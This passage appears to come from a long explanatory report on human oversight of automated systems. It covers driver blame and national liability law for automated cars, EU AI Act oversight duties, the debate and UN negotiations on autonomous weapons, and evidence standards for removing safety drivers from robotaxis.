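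Two well-known accidents can't show how common this is. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested it by giving each of 250 people one of five versions of a story. A partially automated car drives well for a long time, then meets something it can't handle and requests an immediate takeover. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes. In one version the driver has been watching the road. In the other four, the driver has been using the entertainment system or daydreaming, for a short or a long time.

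On a 100-point scale, readers held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but didn't shift any blame to the manufacturer. Distracted drivers got about 10 points more blame than the attentive one, with no significant difference between those who had chosen to do something else and those whose minds had wandered.

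Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility shouldn't exceed their ability to control the car. This seems too generous to a driver who spends minutes reading the news, because choosing to read reduced that ability, just as choosing to drink does for a drunk driver. The argument is more convincing for a driver who daydreams, since long periods of supervision make people's minds wander, and most convincing for one who was watching the road. The ratings come from short fictional stories, though, and a court would hear more evidence.

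The case of the Tempe test driver falls somewhere in between. She was distracted, and Uber had done little to prevent it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Misplaced blame can also make another crash more likely. If the case ends with a driver convicted or a pilot discredited, the manufacturer has less reason to change the design.

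### Do oversight rules do more harm than good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms, such as those that help officials make decisions about individuals. He found two flaws. First, research suggests that people can't do much of what the policies require, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, by offering a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt poor algorithms and shift the blame for mistakes from agencies and suppliers to the staff who use them.

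Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

The argument applies fairly well to cars. A Level 2 system that can't be trusted to brake for a stopped lorry would be unacceptable on its own, but it is acceptable on paper because the rules require a driver to watch it. The experiments and crash investigations give little reason to think drivers will do this reliably. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an official may never find out whether a risk score was wrong, while a driver who is looking ahead can see the lorry.

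There is also a good case for keeping oversight rules. People sometimes prevent disasters, as the crew of the Lion Air aircraft did the day before it crashed. Abolishing a driver's duty to watch wouldn't improve the software, and millions of cars still depend on that duty. Abolishing it also wouldn't automatically make the manufacturer responsible, so a victim might have nobody to hold to account. Oversight rules also give regulators grounds to demand stop controls, training and records, which a company might otherwise leave out.

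The two sides are compatible if regulators require proof that human oversight works. A driver can keep the duty to watch, but the manufacturer shouldn't count on the driver's vigilance in its safety calculations unless it has tested how vigilant drivers are. If the tests show that drivers aren't vigilant enough, the manufacturer has to improve the car or restrict where the system works.

### British, German and Chinese law

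Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car therefore can't qualify, however capable it is, and its driver stays responsible.

For a car that qualifies, the Act requires an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, to answer for how it drives. If a person has to be ready to take over, the Act calls them the "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. They become responsible for the driving again when they take over or when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information or give false safety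 information, and a more serious one if this leads to a death or serious injury. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the road, but must take over without delay when the system requests it or when it is obvious that they should. The car has to record when control passes between the person and the system, which helps to establish which of them was driving. Injured people can claim from the vehicle's keeper, whoever was at fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they weren't at fault.

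Under German law, a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to blame, but its keeper remains liable. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, make sure the technical supervisor's duties are carried out, and have insurance that also covers the supervisor. The manufacturer's duties include assessing the risks and protecting the vehicle against hacking.

China is moving responsibility towards manufacturers. City News Service reports that, under rules adopted in June 2025, the carmaker is mainly responsible for an accident that happens while a Level 3 system is active, and the driver is liable only for failing to respond to a takeover request. A draft traffic law, whose details may change, would also shift liability to the carmaker while Level 3 is active, according to Huang (2026) in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*.

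The table compares the main outcomes for three kinds of crash:

| Crash | United Kingdom | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, no takeover request | Authorised entity answers for the driving, and the insurer pays the victim | Keeper's insurer pays; driver liable unless they show that they weren't at fault | Carmaker mainly responsible |
| Level 3, person ignores a request | User-in-charge, once the time allowed has run out | Driver, as well as the keeper | Driver |
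| No driver | Authorised entity for the driving, licensed operator for oversight | Keeper, plus the manufacturer or supervisor for their own faults | The Level 3 rules don't settle this |

Each country puts responsibility back on the person after they ignore a request to take over, so it matters a great deal whether the request gave them a fair chance to respond. Most of the evidence is in the car's data. City News Service asks whether carmakers will be objective when they store and analyse these logs themselves, how a driver could prove that the system had failed, and who would be punished for a crime. Gong Min, an analyst at the bank UBS, expects disputes over whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions when the accident happened.

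British law comes closest to what tracing requires, because it requires a responsible company to be named before the car goes on the road. But liability alone does not satisfy tracing, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone able and motivated to prevent harm, and a company can pay compensation without employing anyone who understands what its cars will do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

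Article 14 is the best-known general rule on human oversight. It requires the providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is working abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
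- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover knowledge, means and authority, but they don't explicitly require enough time to intervene or a manageable workload. A regulator could still argue that oversight isn't effective without them. The duty to keep people aware of over-reliance also looks optimistic, because warnings had little effect on the San Antonio driver.

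These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. The Act leaves cars, trains, drones and ships' equipment to the laws that already govern their approval. It amends those laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components. The effect on cars will depend on those rules. However, the Act lists AI safety components in road traffic management as a high-risk use, so software that keeps a city's traffic lights safe could have to comply with Article 14 from December 2027.

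## Human control over the use of force

The EU AI Act exempts AI that serves only military purposes, so its rules on human oversight don't cover armed drones. The laws of war do apply to them, but governments disagree about what those laws require of people who use weapons that can choose their own targets, and about whether new rules are necessary.

### Where people can decide during an attack

Suppose an army wants to use drones against the lorries that carry ammunition along a road to the front. An attack has five steps:

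1. **Setting the mission:** A commander decides what the drone may attack, where and until when.
2. **Finding:** The pilot or the drone's software searches the road and notices a vehicle.
3. **Identifying:** The pilot or the software classifies it as an army lorry rather than a farmer's.
4. **Choosing:** The pilot or the software decides to attack this lorry now, with whoever happens to be near it.
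5. **Striking:** The drone flies into the lorry or releases a weapon.

Before launch, the commander can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. During the flight, an operator can approve or refuse each strike, or watch and abort if something looks wrong.

Approving an attack requires a working radio link and enough time to look at the target. Aborting one also requires someone to notice the problem, which people tend to be bad at after a long watch. Limits set in advance still apply when the link fails, but they can't account for a school bus that turns onto the road ten minutes after launch.

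Some invented numbers show what such limits can achieve. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for an army lorry, and the drone passes 40 civilian lorries during its search. The chance that it misidentifies at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If the commander restricts the search to a quarter of the road, where the drone passes only ten civilian lorries, the chance of a mistaken attack falls to about 10%. Allowing the drone only one attack caps the harm from a mistake. Limiting its targets to military radars would probably help more, because few civilian objects resemble one. But the calculation treats each lorry as a separate chance of error. If the software misidentifies one model of farm lorry as an army lorry, it may make the same mistake every time it detects that model.

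### Three kinds of drone

The table shows who does each step with three designs.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with last-stretch guidance | Drone that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mission | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Find | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Choose | Pilot | Pilot, before the link fails | Software, within the mission's limits |
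| Strike | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Abort | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot, until the link fails | Operator, if there is a link and someone is watching |

Last-stretch guidance lets a drone finish an attack when jamming blocks the radio link to its pilot. After the pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, the software tracks the vehicle's image and steers the drone towards it without further commands.

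A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link to the pilot 500 metres from a target lorry takes another 18 seconds to arrive. In that time somebody could walk 25 metres from a house to the lorry, and the pilot could no longer call off the strike. An artillery crew can't call back a shell in flight either. Letting the drone guide itself over the last stretch therefore seems to give up little human control if the flight is short and the drone attacks the vehicle that the pilot marked.

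That second condition can fail if the lorry passes behind trees, because the software then has to decide which of the vehicles that emerge is the right one. The more freedom it has to choose a similar vehicle instead, the closer the drone comes to selecting its own targets. The original US directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, was meant to prevent this. If semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms lost communications, it required them not to attack targets that an operator hadn't selected.

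### What outsiders know about drones in use

Last-stretch guidance is the best documented of these functions in Ukraine, where both sides heavily jam each other's drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, reported in 2025 that this guidance could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Armies want the technology because of gains like these, although the figures come from battlefield experience rather than a controlled comparison.

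There is much less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reports that weapons with some autonomous capabilities may already be in use, and lists three systems:

- **Saker Scout, Ukraine:** The developer told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone had carried out attacks without an operator on a small scale. Nobody has publicly confirmed this independently.
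- **Kargu-2, Libya:** A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used this Turkish drone, and that it could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that it had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to authorise attacks.
- **Gospel, Israel:** This software recommends targets to people and doesn't attack them itself. The worry here is that people approve its recommendations without much thought.

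The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is an older and less disputed example. It circles over an area and dives at radars that it detects by their signals. A person chooses the area and the type of target but not the particular radar.

Outsiders can seldom verify how much a person contributed to an attack. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, public information doesn't always show how involved people were in individual strikes. A software setting may determine whether a drone needs human approval to attack, and the wreckage may look identical either way. A video can show a box around the target but not whether the pilot or the software put it there. Manufacturers may also exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers, or play it down to avoid criticism.

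The drone's records and the operator's commands would be better evidence, but an army has little reason to release them during a war. Autonomy is therefore harder to inspect than the size of a missile stockpile, and the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have happened.

### Objections to weapons that choose their targets

One objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody can predict their behavior well enough, since the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. At a September session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate replied that the laws of war concern a weapon's expected effects and don't require perfect prediction.

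Gunners don't know exactly where a shell will land, but they can measure the typical spread of their shells. The errors of target recognition software depend on what it encounters, including decoys that the enemy designs to fool it. Tests on a range may therefore reveal little about the errors it will make in a particular town.

The laws of war also require judgements that software may be unable to make. The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Before attacking an ammunition lorry, software would have to recognise it and then weigh the advantage of destroying it against the lives of people at a nearby bus stop. That advantage depends on whether the troops it supplies are short of ammunition.

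The best answer is that the commander can make these judgements before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants strict new rules, accepted at the same session that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander could do this for a drone that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea for an hour. It is much harder for a drone that attacks lorries on a busy road all afternoon, because the facts behind the judgement keep changing.

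Another objection applies even to autonomous weapons that identify targets accurately. The ICRC's 2025 speech *Preserving human control over the use of force* warns against accepting a world where "machines can choose who lives and who dies". On this view, killing someone because a sensor reading matches a profile violates their dignity, since nobody has considered them as a person.

A sceptic could reply that a soldier who fires a shell at a distant trench doesn't consider the people in it either, and that most people would rather survive than die with their dignity intact. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, people who opposed them on grounds of dignity would have to justify the extra civilian deaths that resulted from not using them. Even so, some people may reasonably think that a state shouldn't delegate killing to machines, just as they might reject a computer that passed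 death sentences more accurately than judges.

Accountability is a more practical problem. Under the laws of war, duties fall on people and states, not machines, so a commander who launches a drone at random can't blame the software. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a commander carefully uses a well-tested weapon and it hits an ambulance, neither the commander nor the weapon's engineers may have committed a crime, though the state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack. Supporters of these weapons can fairly note that tragic mistakes by human pilots often lead to no conviction either. But a pilot can explain what they saw, while a neural network's records may not show why the weapon hit the ambulance.

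### Reasons to let a weapon choose

The case for autonomy is strongest in defence against missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar six kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, a person who has to approve each interception in turn has two seconds for each. Singapore cited air defence in arguing against a draft requirement that people be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation.

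Such systems still make deadly mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. People were supervising the battery but did not prevent the error. The need for speed justifies autonomy in fewer cases than some of its advocates suggest. A ship under attack has only seconds to respond, but an army hunting for lorries can usually wait for a pilot to look at the target.

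Jamming is another reason to give drones autonomy. If an army's drones can't attack without a radio link, the enemy can defeat them with a transmitter. A drone that loses its link can crash or fly home, but then the attack fails. In many cases, software only needs to guide the drone over the last stretch, because the pilot can choose the target before the link breaks. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Jamming is therefore a good reason to let software finish an attack, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target.

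Some governments also argue that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate claims that the weapons have big advantages in protecting civilians. This could be true in some situations, because a drone isn't afraid or angry and can risk destruction to get a better look at a possible target.

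No public combat data show that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people. The fairest comparison would be with a person who uses the same software as an aid, since that person could catch some of its errors. An army may also field thousands of copies of one program. Unlike a tired pilot's single bad decision, a fault in that program could affect every drone that meets the same situation.

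### What different standards require

The Pentagon revised the US directive in January 2023 but kept its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. Someone might exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch the weapon.

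The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The directive is stricter than its best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", suggests, but the same department writes the rule, interprets it and can waive the senior review.

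The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with firmer limits, which would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire these weapons.

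Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. Under this rule, the drone on the ammunition road could attack army lorries but not civilian lorries that the army had borrowed.

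These proposals protect a soldier on foot better than a soldier in a tank. This difference is difficult to defend on grounds of dignity, because the tank's crew also die without anyone choosing them. It makes more sense as a way to prevent unlawful attacks, since software can probably recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a surrender.

In September 2026, a UN expert group agreed on elements of a possible international instrument. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to its chair, the elements include:

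- a description of lethal autonomous weapons
- a requirement for control and human judgement, so that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The description depends on what a weapon can do. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained that neither the weapon's purpose nor its main function matters. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The description covers a weapon that chooses within a class. This suggests that it covers a drone that can choose between lorries, even if its pilot always marks the target, but not a drone that can only follow a marked lorry. An inspector would need access to the software to tell the two drones apart.

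Much of the final argument was about whether people must be able to intervene during an attack. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous supervision, and preferred "control and human judgment". Canada said control could be direct or indirect, and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control would make people's involvement remote or merely procedural. Israel's and Bangladesh's concerns are both reasonable, but changing the word order doesn't resolve either.

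The practical limits also became weaker. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft from December, called for limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and number of attacks, and for ways to deactivate a weapon in time. It set no figures, so one army might allow a duration of an hour and another a week. A later draft dropped the limit on the number of attacks, and at the September session several delegations asked the chair to restore it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text also lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, but still considers the text good enough to start negotiations.

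| | US directive, 2023 version | Red Cross proposals | UN expert group's elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must do | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement | Control the weapon's effects in each attack | Exercise control and judgement to comply with the law |
| Weapons that target people | Allowed, usually after senior review | Banned | No specific ban in the July 2026 draft |
| Objects that are only temporarily military | Allowed if the attack is lawful | Banned as targets | No specific ban in the July 2026 draft |
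| Legal force | Binds the US military | Would bind states that joined the treaty | None |

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. The Afghan news agency Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

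Their reasons differed somewhat. Russia had said in September that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, had said on record that the group's work shouldn't lead to a binding treaty. China had asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, without saying whether the result should be binding. Ukraine needs drones that can withstand jamming, but it was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

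The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others support. Russian objections about procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

Under the compromise, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

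The group now has to develop an instrument rather than only hold another round of discussion, but binding rules are not guaranteed. The countries that opposed such rules in November can do so again in 2028.

Supporters could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments have gone outside the convention before, to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could set clear limits for the states that accepted it, but might not bind the countries with the largest arsenals.

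## Withdrawing human control in stages

A robotaxi company can withdraw people gradually and check the results of each step before taking the next, whereas an army has to decide how much control to leave to a drone before launching it.

### From a safety driver to an empty seat

The usual sequence has four steps:

| Step | Who is in the car | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trained employee in the driver's seat, called a safety driver | The safety driver, by steering or braking |
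| 2 | An employee in another seat | The employee, usually only by stopping the car |
| 3 | Staff riding as passengers, or nobody | Remote staff |
| 4 | Members of the public | Remote staff, though passengers can ask the car to pull over |

Each step removes a way for people to correct the car's mistakes. Someone in the passenger seat can stop a car that is drifting towards a cyclist, but can't steer it away. Before the company removes a person, it therefore needs to know how often that person still had to intervene.

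A new city, a motorway or snow widens the operational design domain, and the company then repeats some of the steps. Waymo and Tesla have gone through them quite differently:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Public rides with a safety driver | Phoenix area, 2017 | San Francisco Bay Area, 2025 |
| Employee in another seat | Phoenix area, 2017 | Austin, June 2025 |
| Public rides with no employee in the car | Phoenix area, open to everyone from October 2020 | Austin, in a few cars from January 2026 |
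| First public motorway rides | November 2025, with no employee | Austin, September 2025, with the employee back in the driver's seat |

Waymo took more than three years to go from its first public rides to a driverless service open to everyone, and another five to offer rides on motorways. By June 2026 it was running over 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 US cities, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. In Austin, Tesla took seven months to go from rides with an employee in the passenger seat to rides with no employee in the car.

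Tesla had reason to think it could move faster, because its customers had already driven billions of miles with its Level 2 system. But those miles reflect how safely the car and driver perform together. If the driver brakes in time to prevent a collision, there is no crash to record. Supervised driving can reveal where the software struggles, but it can't establish how often the car would crash alone. Outsiders also know less about Tesla's robotaxis, because in 2025 Tesla had the US road safety regulator keep the company's descriptions of their crashes confidential.

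### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves. If a car has a chance r of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence, the probability of seeing no events has to fall to 5%, which happens when rn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its event rate r is about 3/n. The table applies this to the US rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

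| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles (443 million km). Waymo's cars, which drive four million miles a week, would need about 16 months. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

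Even then, the company would only have shown that its cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 53 years at Waymo's pace. A much larger fleet could drive those miles sooner, but if its cars were no safer than human drivers, about 120 people would die before it finished.

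The calculation also assumes that the software and the type of road stay the same. Companies update their software often, and miles driven by an old version count only if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. Miles on city streets are weak evidence of safety on motorways, where the car needs to detect a stopped lorry from much farther away. A company can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles before each step, so it has to rely partly on events more common than deaths.

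### Why disengagements mislead

A disengagement happens when the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes over during a test. For years California made companies report disengagements, and journalists ranked the companies by the miles between them.

Suppose company A tests on wide suburban roads and its drivers take over once every 20,000 miles. Company B tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so once every 2,000 miles. Company A looks ten times better, although company B may have the more capable car. Company A could improve its figure further by choosing easier roads, or by discouraging its drivers from intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.

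A count of disengagements gives a clumsy lane change the same weight as a near miss with a child. It also leaves out any failure that the safety driver doesn't notice, and safety drivers notice less as the car improves. A falling count can therefore mean that the car is better or that the driver is paying less attention.

Asking what would have happened without the intervention is more informative. In 2020 Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers, in which it simulated the outcome of each disengagement. It counted 47 collisions or other contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 in simulation. The method still relies on Waymo to predict how other road users would have reacted, but it comes closer to measuring the risk of removing the safety driver.

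### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

Once a company has removed its safety drivers, it can count real crashes. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates. The study covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and excludes motorways.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
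|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Injury crash with another vehicle at a junction | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag crash with another vehicle at a junction | 91% | 76% to 98% |

They also found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The first interval in the table is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end would be a large improvement.

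Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million miles of the cars' driving and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Claims are a useful check because insurers don't depend on police reports. However, Waymo had only two claims for bodily injury, and it supplied its own data.

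The main disagreements concern the human benchmark:

- **Missing crashes:** US government researchers estimate that people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor contacts. Researchers must therefore adjust the human figures upwards, and the size of the adjustment affects the result.
- **Roads and times:** A robotaxi that spends its evenings downtown faces different dangers from a commuter in the same county. Comparing similar streets helps but can't remove every difference.
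- **The average driver:** Human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car could be better than this average but worse than a sober, attentive person.
- **Other harm:** Crash counts leave out an ambulance that gets stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

Independent researchers have less detailed data. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *Nature Communications*, compared crashes of about 2,100 vehicles with driving automation and 35,000 without it under matched circumstances. Vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. These results are hard to apply to robotaxis because many of the crashes involved test cars with safety drivers, and the data didn't show how far each kind of vehicle had driven in each situation. But they are a good reason to examine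 those situations separately, because a system can have an excellent average and still crash more often in some of them.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to relying on such averages at all. One of their concerns is that automation could transfer risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians, and robotaxis covering the same distance would kill 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half, even though pedestrians gain nothing from riding in the cars. Waymo's figures for pedestrians suggest that its cars have not shifted risk onto them, but another company would have to show the same for its cars.

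### What the data can establish about deaths

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 127 million miles by the end of September 2025. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, and another vehicle then struck him.

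Two deaths in 127 million miles gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from a sixth of the national rate to five times as high. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because a death in a two-car collision is counted once in the national rate, which includes both cars' miles, while Waymo's rate counts the same death but includes only Waymo's miles.

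The fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. In 2021 Waymo also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating crashes that people caused can't show how often the software would cause new kinds of crash, such as the one in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman it had failed to recognise.

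### The safety case and the UN rules

Since mileage alone can't justify an early step, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that wants to extend its service to motorways might claim that its car can drive on certain roads at up to 65 mph without unreasonable risk. It would argue that the car detects stationary vehicles in time, merges safely and can reach the hard shoulder after a fault. Its evidence might include track tests at full speed, simulated merges and several months of rides with staff on board.

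A safety case makes it easier to find weak points in the argument that a system is safe. If a car reaches the shoulder in every simulation but the company never tested it with a failed steering motor, an inspector can see that this test is missing. But the company writes the safety case itself, and may overlook the same hazards there as in its design.

The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 are built around this approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, sets out what a manufacturer must have:

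- a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with independent audits
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, with proof that the simulations are credible
- a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain
- monitoring in service, with reports to the authorities
- a recorder that stores safety data in a standard format

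The rules contain few numbers. They include a provision that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but set no maximum crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely on these processes more than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes sense for a machine that no fixed set of tests could cover, but it leaves a lot to the approving authority's judgement. That judgement can affect other countries, because many will have to accept each other's approvals.

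The general standard is that a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety principles, proposes the same standard and explains that it is higher than that of the average driver, who may be distracted or drunk. The higher standard increases the mileage needed to show that a fleet is safe enough. About 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver. Without those deaths, the human rate would fall to roughly 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 390 million miles without a death to show that it matches this rate.

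Nobody has measured how often a competent and careful driver crashes. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply the concept. They might compare the car with a model of a good driver or with a list of good behaviours, and the guidance recommends neither over the other.

A safety standard based on a model driver can be too low. Suppose the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the driver stops in about 30 metres. A car that brakes equally hard but reacts in 0.3 seconds stops in 17. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, the model driver hits the child at over 40 km/h. A car that did the same would meet the standard, even though it could have stopped. Some respondents to an earlier British consultation also said the standard was unambitious given what the cars can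 do. The Department for Transport replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that could save lives. A partial solution would be to require the car to avoid any crash it is physically able to avoid, as well as those a good driver would avoid.

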